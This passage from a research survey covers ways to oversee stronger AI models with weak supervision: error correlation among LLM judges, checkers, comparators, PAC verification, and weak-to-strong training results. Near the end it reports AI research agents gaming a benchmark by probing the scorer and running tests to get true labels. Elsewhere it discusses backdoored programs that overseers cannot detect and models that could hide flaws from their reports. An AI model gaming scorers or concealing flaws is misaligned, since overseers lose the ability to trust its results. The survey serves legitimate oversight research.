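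Newer models are more accurate but share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 pairs. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20.

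Wrong reference labels could explain part of this difference, because even three perfect judges would all appear to err on every mislabeled pair. Each of the strong models made only about 32 errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested small models, whose many real errors would mask the effect.

### Which kinds of diversity help

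A vote among repeated answers from one model adds little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of copies of a single Qwen3 model.

Using models from different families is a real improvement on that. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve competition problems separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions that one of the models had produced for each problem. This gave the right answer to 17 of 30 problems, the most that any choice among those solutions could get. A majority vote among the 12 solutions gave the right answer to 11.

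Competition problems suit this method because there are many ways to be wrong, so mistaken answers rarely coincide. Liu calculates a "shared-error floor", the probability that all the models agree on the same wrong answer. For M models it is

sᴹ × (probability that all M are wrong),

where s is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 5% of questions and s is 0.5, the floor is 0.3%. But a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the floor is the full 5%. An overseer who asks judges to approve or reject work therefore loses much of the benefit that Liu found. In Liu's tests the floor was zero on the competition problems, 3% on graduate-level science questions and 14% on a broad multiple-choice test.

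Voting worked less well on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Researchers have tried several other ways to make judges err differently:

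| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reword the instructions, reorder the options or make sampling more random | No real change: 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes, against 2.18 before (Kohli) |
| Have judges reason step by step | More shared errors: 1.94 effective votes (Kohli) |
| Keep only the best judge from each developer | 1.93 effective votes from seven judges (Kohli) |
| Add a copy of a judge trained with a different random seed | A gain of 0.11 effective votes (Hossain and colleagues) |
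| Use a different neural network architecture | May not be enough, on preliminary evidence (Goel and colleagues) |
| Add five small open-weight models to six stronger ones | From 1.88 to 3.83 effective votes (Hossain and colleagues) |

Different types of judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper alternative to language models. On 82 of 83 questions that this judge confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

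Mixing strong and weak models reduced shared errors the most, but it did not always improve the verdicts. The mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Weak members can add new information and still lower the panel's accuracy, because all votes count equally.

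People may differ more than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, that study used people's majority answers as the true labels, so a mistake shared by most people would have been counted as correct. Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because predictions can be checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 were typical for human forecasters. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better.

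Some proposals use information from outside the panel of judges. Hossain and colleagues use a small set of trusted answers to choose between voting rules, though on eight factuality datasets their method chose a plain majority vote every time. *JuryProbe* (2026) sends factual claims to be checked against sources when the judges agree to accept them but that agreement looks risky.

### Combining weak supervisors to train a student

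A panel of weak models can also label the training data for a stronger one. Sang, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), using GPT-2 models to classify proposed answers to science exam questions as correct or incorrect. They trained the weak supervisors on true labels and the stronger students only on the supervisors' labels.

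Some of the supervisors were built by boosting and others by bagging, which trains each model on a different random sample of the training data and then combines their predictions by vote.

| Combined supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy, before and after | Largest student's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 17 small models, bagging | 66.1% → 68.9% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| 7 medium models, bagging | 69.4% → 71.4% | 73.0% → 73.8% |
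| 3 small models, AdaBoost | 68.5% → 68.6% | 68.5% → 67.6% |

With 2,000 test cases, chance can move a score by about a percentage point, so none of the changes in the students' accuracy is strong evidence of a real effect. Bagging probably did improve the supervisors, but the largest student gained little from this. Sang and colleagues suggest that the gap between supervisor and student may have been too wide.

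AdaBoost's first model was right 68.5% of the time on its own, the second 63.8% and the third 52.0%. The later models needed to beat chance only on the reweighted examples, but the combined supervisor gained only 0.1 percentage points, which suggests they had learned little from those examples either.

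## Weak labels combined with a reliable checker

A vote cannot correct a mistake that all the judges make, because it uses no information from outside the panel. A checker can supply that information. It is a procedure for testing whether a proposed answer is right, even if it could not have found the answer. For example, factoring a large number can be very hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. With a checker, even a supervisor who is usually wrong can help train an accurate student.

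### A strong learner with mostly wrong labels

Boosting combines a weak learner with true labels. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, a strong learner for which most of the labels it gets from outside may be wrong. Language models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse, and the paper examines how much outside help would prevent this.

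Their analysis concerns a fixed set of prompts (the questions or tasks given to the model). They assume that the student can fit any training data exactly, so if 30% of the training answers to a prompt are "7", it will answer "7" 30% of the time. They also assume a checker that determines without error whether an answer from the student is good, and a supervisor who correctly answers at least a fraction β of any subset of the prompts. The supervisor need not know which answers are correct, and the correct ones may all be for the easiest prompts.

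Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student answers every prompt k times.
2. The checker looks for a correct answer to each prompt. If there is one, it joins the training data with a weight of 1.
3. The supervisor answers each remaining prompt once. These answers join the training data unchecked, and share a total weight of α.
4. The student trains on all the data collected so far.

The theorem says that the student's final error on these prompts is at most ε after

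T = ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, if k is at least (2 ln T + ln N)/β, where N is the number of prompts. This holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

Suppose there are 10,000 programming tasks and the supervisor solves only a tenth of any set of them, so β = 0.1. With ε = α = 0.01, the formula gives 53 + 20 + 1 = 74 rounds, and the student has to attempt each task 179 times per round. The checker therefore has to test about 130 million programs.

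In the proof, the supervisor solves at least a tenth of the remaining tasks in each round, so the number without a correct answer falls from 10,000 to at most 9,000, then 8,100, and is below 40 after 53 rounds. When the supervisor solves a task, the training data may already contain many wrong answers to it. But fewer tasks share the weight α in each round, so later answers count for more, and the correct one has at least a tenth of the total weight for that task. The student will therefore produce it at least 10% of the time, and the chance that it fails to do so in all 179 attempts is less than one in 100 million. From then on, the checker adds a correct answer with a weight of 1 in every round, while the total weight of the wrong answers to that task never exceeds 0.09. After 20 such rounds, the student gets the task right more than 99.5% of the time.

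AdaBoost needs an edge γ over a coin toss, and the number of rounds grows as 1/γ². Here the supervisor only has to be right some of the time, and the number of rounds grows as 1/β. This is possible because the checker picks out the rare correct answers once the student can reproduce them.

### How much the assumptions contain

Read literally, the condition requires the supervisor to be able to solve every task when asked about it alone, because "any subset" includes a single prompt, and the only positive fraction of one prompt is the whole prompt. For an error of 1%, the proof requires less, but the supervisor must still keep solving a tenth of the remaining tasks until only about 50 of the 10,000 are left. If there are 500 tasks the supervisor can never solve, β falls to zero once only those remain. This is the same kind of requirement as boosting's edge on every distribution.

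Amin and colleagues discuss this problem using a simpler method. If the checker could also test the supervisor's answers, we could keep sending the unsolved tasks back to the supervisor, and 44 rounds would leave fewer than 1% unsolved. They expect this to fail in practice, because people would solve the easiest tasks first and then succeed on far fewer of the others. They argue that an improving student could keep β from falling sharply, since people could correct its nearly right drafts instead of starting from scratch. This is plausible for programming, but the theorem assumes a constant β rather than deriving it.

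An error in the checker does more lasting damage than an error by the supervisor. Suppose the checker accepts programs with a certain security hole. Once the student writes such a program, the task counts as solved and never returns to the supervisor. The flawed program can be included in the training data in every round with a weight of 1, and training rewards the student for writing similar programs. Amin and colleagues leave imperfect checkers to future work.

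They tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained for five rounds on 7,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round.

| Training data | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% |
| Student's own answers, unchecked | 15.3% |
| Solutions written by people (one round) | 36.9% |
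| Student's own answers, checked | 37.1% |
| Checked answers, plus supervisor's answers to randomly chosen problems | 42.0% |
| Checked answers, plus supervisor's answers to unsolved problems | 44.6% |

The supervisor in this experiment was the original Gemma 2 2B, which had 56,000 attempts per round across the problems it received. Amin and colleagues used the known answer to each problem to pick out any correct attempts. The supervisor was therefore no more capable than the student was at the start, and the improvement came from the known answers and the additional attempts. In another version, half of the supervisor's answers were wrong, and the student still reached 43.8%. This supports the claim that a student with a good checker can learn despite bad labels.

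The benefit on new problems is less certain, since the theorem covers only the training prompts. On a set of Python tasks with just 374 training problems, adding the supervisor's answers to unsolved tasks raised accuracy on the training tasks from 63% to 69%. Accuracy on new tasks hardly changed, going from 32.0% to 32.8%.

### Choosing among many answers

A checker can also be useful without any training. If a model only sometimes solves a problem, we can ask it several times and use the checker to pick the best answer. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues study how good the selection method has to be in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026). They separate coverage, which is whether the candidates include a correct answer, from identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes that answer from the others.

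Their main tool is a comparator, a model that sees two candidates and chooses one. Suppose that on every pair of a good and a bad candidate, it chooses the good one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. If we repeat the comparison r times independently, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²), the same form as the bound for AdaBoost. With k candidates there are fewer than k² such pairs, so the probability of choosing a bad candidate when a good one is available is at most

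k² × exp(−2rσ²).

For eight candidates, a comparator that is right 90% of the time on every pair needs 29 votes per pair to bring this bound below 1%. At 60% accuracy it needs 439 votes, and at 54% it needs 2,739.

We can reduce these numbers by first having a critic screen the candidates one at a time. If each call to the critic rejects a bad candidate with probability one half, five calls per candidate divide the bound by 32, and the comparator with 60% accuracy needs only 265 votes. But if the critic also rejects good candidates in 2% of calls, those five calls can raise the probability of failure by as much as ten percentage points.

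The formula requires votes that are independent and more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. Repeated votes from one model can be statistically independent, since each is a fresh sample, but they do not help on pairs where the model consistently picks the wrong answer.

### Good answers can be common and still hard to recognise

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that even if nearly everything a model produces is good, a judge may be unable to learn what good answers look like and reject the exceptions. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to write any of 100 programs for a task. One of them contains a backdoor, and the overseer has no information about which one.

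If program 17 has the backdoor, for example, a comparator with an edge must choose program 58 over it more than half the time, and if program 58 has the backdoor, the comparator must choose program 17 more than half the time. But the overseer sees the same programs with the same frequencies in both cases, so the comparator's choices have the same probabilities in both. These two probabilities add up to at most one, so they cannot both exceed one half. Drawing more samples does not help, because they come from the same 100 programs. A random choice is safe 99% of the time, and no selection method can guarantee a higher rate without further evidence, such as a test that triggers the backdoor.

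The opposite problem is a lack of good candidates. If a model has no chance of solving a fifth of the tasks, even a perfect selector cannot solve more than 80% of them, however many candidates there are.

### How much selection recovers in practice

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the models. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each task. Critics screened the patches, and a comparator chose among those that remained.

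A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of the eight patches was correct on 79.0%, and the selected patch was correct on 76.4%. Selection recovered 9.4 of the 12 available percentage points, or 78%. Of the 118 unsolved tasks, 105 had no correct patch among the eight, so better selection could have solved only the other 13. Doubling the number of patches to 16 raised the share of tasks with a correct patch only to 79.2%.

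More votes made little difference. Without the critics, one comparison vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2% and fifteen gave 75.9%. We would expect this if most of the remaining mistakes were on pairs where the comparator consistently picked the wrong patch.

More information did help the comparator in a separate test, where Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only what the comparator could see. Its edge was 0.04 when it saw the patches and the problem description, and 0.09 when it could also access the rest of the code. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and selection recovered 40% of the available gain, up from 24%. If the edge held on every pair, the formula would require a fifth as many votes at 0.09 as at 0.04.

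For oversight, it matters whether this works when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. The main experiment doesn't test this, because GPT-5.4 nano compared its own patches. A better test used difficult mathematics problems, with Qwen3-1.7B judging answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with almost twice as many parameters. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 71.2%, where the maximum possible was 75.0%. But the judge came from a newer generation of models, so it may not have been weaker despite being smaller.

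### Checking a rule from an untrusted learner

So far, someone has had to check individual answers. An overseer may instead want to check a whole rule that a more capable system has learned, using far fewer examples than learning the rule would take. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls this PAC verification. A prover proposes a hypothesis and tries to convince a verifier that it is good. If the prover is honest, the verifier must end up with a good hypothesis with high probability, and a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, must have only a small chance of getting a bad hypothesis accepted.

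Verification is easy in the realisable setting, where the class contains a perfect rule. Suppose an AI system claims that its rule for detecting flawed programs is never wrong. The verifier tests the rule on 90 random programs with true labels and rejects it after a single mistake. A rule with an error above 5% would pass with probability below 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The verifier needs no more examples for a complicated rule than for a simple one, but the number needed to learn the rule grows in proportion to the VC dimension d of its class.

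The agnostic setting is harder because the verifier also has to know how well other rules would do. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a rule with 15% error could be remarkably good or very poor, depending on the lowest error that any rule in the class can achieve. An overseer needs this comparison if they suspect that the prover is holding back a better rule, but not if they only need the error to stay below a fixed limit.

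The prover can help by giving evidence that no rule in the class does much better than the proposed one. Suppose every rule in the class has the form "flawed if the program has at least t lines". The prover reports that 10% of all programs are flawed and have fewer than 200 lines, and that another 10% are sound and have at least 300. If t is below 200, the rule wrongly rejects all the long sound programs, and if t is 200 or more, it wrongly approves all the short flawed ones. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 10%, so a proposed rule with an error of 15% is within five percentage points of the best. The verifier only has to estimate the two reported percentages from its own sample.

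Evidence of this kind may reveal only half of the lowest possible error, so the verifier may have to accept a rule with almost twice that error. For rules that combine d such limits, Goldwasser and colleagues show that verification takes on the order of √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning takes on the order of d. With d = 10,000, verification might take hundreds of examples and learning tens of thousands, depending on the constants. They also construct a class of rules for which verification takes about as many examples as learning.

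Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the saving can't be larger than this in the agnostic setting, because the verifier needs at least on the order of √d examples. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common programs and the class contains every possible labeling of them. In one world each program has a fixed label, so some rule is perfect. In another, a coin toss decides the label each time a program appears, so no rule beats chance. Until the verifier sees the same program twice, the labels look equally random in both worlds, and a dishonest prover could describe the wrong world. The chance of a repeat reaches one half after about 118 draws.

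### What the verifier has to sample

The verifier can sometimes do better if the labels come from a fixed function. In a protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier sends the prover many unlabeled cases and asks for their labels and a hypothesis. The verifier already knows some of the labels, but the prover must not be able to tell which, and the verifier rejects the prover's work if any of those labels are wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues use a similar idea for a class where learning from random examples is thought to be infeasible, and the learner has to choose which cases to ask about. The verifier has the prover answer those questions and hides among them some that the verifier can already answer.

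Such spot checks are good at catching frequent errors but not rare ones. If the prover mislabels 0.5% of the cases, 90 hidden checks have only a 36% chance of catching an error. A model that misbehaves on one case in a million would almost certainly pass.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes PAC verification as an interaction between a computationally weak verifier and a powerful but untrusted prover. This closely resembles a person overseeing a more capable AI system. But the verifier needs true labels for its own random sample of cases, drawn from the distribution on which it will use the learned rule. A proof that the prover ran the agreed training procedure can't replace these labels, because the prover may have used skewed data. If people can label only the easy cases, their checks don't measure the rule's accuracy on the hard ones, and a capable prover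 may recognise which cases they can check.

### Proofs, tests and judgments of honesty

Some tasks have a reliable checker that takes little compute to run. Blocksworld is a puzzle about moving blocks into a given arrangement, and a simple program can check any proposed plan. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a model write five plans for each puzzle, the first plan worked 59.5% of the time. Using the checker to choose among the five raised the success rate to 99.0%. Model judges did equally well, but the whole process then used six times as much text.

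A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. On a set of difficult theorems, model judges without access to the checker chose among five attempted proofs of each theorem, which raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.0%. That difference could be due to chance. The checker would have achieved 32.3%, the share of theorems for which at least one of the five attempts was valid.

Tests for ordinary code are less reliable. In a set of competitive programming problems, a correct program was available for 81.0%, but choosing a program with the help of the published tests found a correct one for only 75.2%, because incorrect programs could also pass those tests.

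Selection helped little or lowered performance where judges had to rely on their opinion of an answer. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, it raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.5% while using 12 times as much text. On a task that required sentences containing certain concepts, it lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%, because the comparator's preferences did not match the requirement. These tasks also left less room for improvement than Blocksworld, so the lack of a checker may not fully explain the difference.

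An exact checker for finished work may not help judge the steps along the way. Sunkaraneni and colleagues illustrate this with a logical formula of the form "A or B", where A is a single variable and B is a complicated formula. A complete solution is easy to check, and setting A to true solves the problem at once. But if a model starts by setting A to false, a judge can tell whether this was a mistake only by working out whether B has a solution, which may be extremely hard. An overseer deciding whether to stop an AI agent halfway through a long task could face the same difficulty.

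Honesty and intent are harder to check than any of these tasks. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement says what they meant. Similarly, people can't tell from a program's test results why the model wrote it. In the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, answers correctly on every case that people can label. If human approval replaced the checker in Amin and colleagues' algorithm, people would accept the false report that the diamond is safe, and the algorithm would train the student to repeat it. A comparator that saw only the video would have no edge, and a verifier's labeled examples could not include cases of skilful tampering.

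Some questions about a model's honesty are easy to check. If the model reports that its program passed all the tests, the overseer can rerun them. But rerunning them will not reveal whether the model noticed a flaw that the tests do not cover and left it out of the report.

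## OpenAI's experiment: strong models trained on weak models' labels

Where no checker exists, the student has to supply the correct information. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI hoped that a large language model could draw it from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous amount of text. A second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model for a particular task. In a paper released in December 2023 and published in 2024, the team measured how much of a large model's knowledge they could bring out by fine-tuning it on a much weaker model's labels.

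### The design

People who supervise a superhuman model would have no true labels with which to measure their success. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman one. For each task they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels for half of the training examples and had it label the other half. This model is the supervisor.
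2. They fine-tuned a large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, which gives the ceiling.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

A side experiment with images shows how to calculate the performance gap recovered. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 photographs. The student was a simple classifier built on top of DINO, a network that had learned from images without any labels. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and a student trained on true labels 74.9%, so

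performance gap recovered = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%.

With a weaker version of DINO, the student recovered a larger share of the gap, 57.8%, but was right on only 60.7% of the photographs. Its ceiling was 63.7%, so the gap was smaller.

### Results by task

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, but by very different amounts.

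| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | Recovery falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear improvement |

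The language questions covered subjects such as science, ethics and common sense. In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game so far and predicted the best next move. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students solve fewer puzzles than the same model solved without fine-tuning.

A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. Of the three tasks, predicting these preferences is closest to how developers oversee models in practice, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that simply training on human feedback will probably not be enough to align superhuman models.

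OpenAI's researchers found a different remedy for each task. On chess, they placed two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student. The supervisor trained the first, the first labeled new puzzles for the second, and the second labeled puzzles for the student. This clearly helped the largest students. In early tests, the same method helped only a little on the language tasks and did not help reward models. For reward models, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using people's ratings, and this raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points.

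### The confidence loss

On the language tasks, the remedy was to let the student's own opinion count. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to match the supervisor's label, which is a probability that the answer is "yes". The confidence loss replaces this target with

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict,

where the student's verdict is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

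Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With α = 0.75 and the student's 80% rounded up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%, so training makes the student slightly more confident in its disagreement. This helps if the student is right, but reinforces its mistake if the supervisor is right.

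With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. It also uses some information about the true labels, because the cutoff for rounding is set so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is roughly how Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets. An overseer who did not know how often "yes" was right would have to estimate it from the supervisor's labels. Setting the cutoff this way mattered little for most datasets but a lot for a few.

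### How much the students copied

Agnostic learning theory implies that, with unlimited data, a student model able to reproduce its supervisor's labels will learn to copy them. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiment had limited data and copied their supervisors only in part.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that peak requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels raised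 recovery by only about 5 points.

Agreement rates also show copying. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A student that was always right would agree with it on exactly 70%. If a student agrees on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%. In the experiments, the agreement rate of students trained in the ordinary way was often noticeably higher than their supervisors' accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the weak labels it had learned from.

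More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited. Later theorems attribute such gains to what a student cannot represent, or to how correct and incorrect labels are distributed among similar cases. The trend is encouraging, but it concerns the mistakes of small language models, which a large model's pretraining had no particular reason to cover.

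### When the mistakes are easy to learn

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues changed the kind of mistakes the supervisor made while keeping its error rate the same. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a language model computes internally for each question in a science dataset. The supervisor used only some of these numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce every mistake the supervisor made.

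| Source of the label errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor the student can reproduce exactly | Little or no more accurate than the supervisor |
| Random flips, at the same error rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A reproducible supervisor's labels, with random flips added | About as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips |

In the last case, training a single student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of random label noise predicts.

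The same thing happened when they fine-tuned whole language models. If the supervisor's mistakes all fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model. If the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

The most worrying result came from a test that made imitation trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor had labeled the answer correct, then asked for the student's opinion. The student could match its training labels by copying the stated label. Average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although it remained substantial on several tasks. The student's knowledge of the subject was unchanged, but ordinary training no longer elicited it.

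### Easy training cases and hard test cases

Supervisors can also label easy cases correctly but hard ones badly. To isolate the effect of difficulty, Burns and colleagues trained models on true labels for easy cases only. Chess puzzles suit this experiment because each has a difficulty rating based on how well people solve it. The team trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher.

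The models did no better on the hard puzzles than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. But training on easy puzzles did help with somewhat harder ones, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. An overseer who tested only these somewhat harder puzzles would see steady improvement and would not know that it stops on the hardest ones.

Results on the language tasks were better. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full range. When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when small models could answer them, so some of the questions it rated hard may not have been.

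### Two differences from overseeing a superhuman model

Burns and colleagues name two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human writing. The student models in their experiments had never practised imitating small language models. A model that can easily predict its human overseer's verdict would be more like the students that saw the supervisor's opinion printed next to the question. It could become the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe.

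The second is that the students may have seen the answers, or something close to them, in pretraining. People who know the answers to school science questions discuss them all over the internet. No such text exists for work beyond human ability, so a superhuman model's knowledge of it might be harder to bring out. The prompting results suggest that this matters. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well after reading five correctly labeled examples as after fine-tuning on thousands, so the knowledge was already easy to bring out.

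The DINO experiment avoids the second problem, since DINO had never seen a labeled image. Its students still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap. But people easily recognise objects in photographs, so the experiment does not test knowledge that no person has.

Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the true answer easier to find in a model's internal activations. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that still had to be trained on true labels. The probe's average accuracy was 72% on the original models and 78% on models fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels.

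A commenter on the paper questioned whether beating the supervisor is the right goal. If the labels express what people want, a student that departs from them goes against their wishes. The experiment better fits a situation in which people know what outcome they want but cannot tell which program will produce it. In that case, the commenter argued, it would make more sense to describe the outcome to an instruction-following model than to train it on labels little better than guesses. Whether weak labels are worth using therefore depends on how well the student would do without them.

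### What the student could already do

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports this comparison for open-weight models. In one experiment, the supervisors were the smallest models in two families, OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. On multiple-choice questions about science and social situations, OLMo2-1B averaged 43.1% accuracy and Qwen3-0.6B averaged 52.6%. Larger models from the same family then learned from their answers.

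| Student | Before fine-tuning | After weak labels | After true labels | Performance gap recovered | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 87% |

The fifth column measures progress from the supervisor's accuracy, as Burns and colleagues do, and the last column measures it from the student's own accuracy before fine-tuning. OLMo2-13B appears to have recovered 83% of the gap in the fifth column, but it would have scored 81% there without any fine-tuning. The weak labels raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The Qwen3 students got most of the benefit of true labels from the weak ones.

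Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its answers was correct. They kept only the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct. OLMo2-13B's share of the possible improvement rose from 12% to 96%, and the lowest share across eight students was 93%. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter, keeping the supervisor's highest-confidence labels, and found that it helped only when the labels were very bad.

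The network used true labels on a different set of multiple-choice questions to learn to recognise mistakes, so it helps an overseer who has known answers to a related task. It worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Even with a network trained on labelled chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B scored 41.5%, compared with 54.5% with true labels.

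Four of the five Qwen3 students did better at chess puzzles after training on filtered weak labels than on true ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on filtered weak labels and 39.9% after training on true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead trained it on true labels for the filtered puzzles, it solved 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from choosing better puzzles, and the score of a student trained on true labels is not always an upper limit for one trained on weak labels.

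### Replications with other models

Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic effect. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, including the original 22 language tasks. Four datasets were uninformative because supervisor, student and ceiling all had near-perfect scores. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21. Goel and colleagues used a similar design to study model similarity, with 12 pairs of models and 15 of the tasks.

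The remedies were harder to reproduce. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This doesn't contradict the original result, since Burns and colleagues saw large gains only with much larger students. Having the student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels, did not consistently help. EleutherAI also points out that many rounds of relabeling might lead the student to whichever rule is most natural to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task. Removing the labels that seemed most out of place based on the student's internal activations gave worse results than ordinary training.

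Others have tried to improve the supervision by combining several weak models. *EnsemW2S* reports that this improved a Qwen2.5-7B student by 2 to 3.2 percentage points on three datasets, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points when the test questions were harder than the training ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the student learns during training how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was.

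Wen and colleagues set AI agents to work on the problem, but the methods the agents found did not always carry over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on chat preferences, 0.94 in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made performance worse in code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on what the student could do without training, which was much less for code.

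They suspect a similar cause for the lack of a clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The method they tried corrects weak labels using the base model's preferences between answers, and those preferences were too slight to correct much. They only asked the model to choose A or B, and asking it to reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

The agents also found ways to get true labels without learning from the supervisor. Some submitted both possible answers to a test question to see which one raised their score. On the coding task, they tested the programs by running them. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but the agents kept finding tricks that the researchers had not expected. When a method scores well on this benchmark, we have to check that its information came from the student's knowledge and not from the scoring system.

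### Where weak labels taught little

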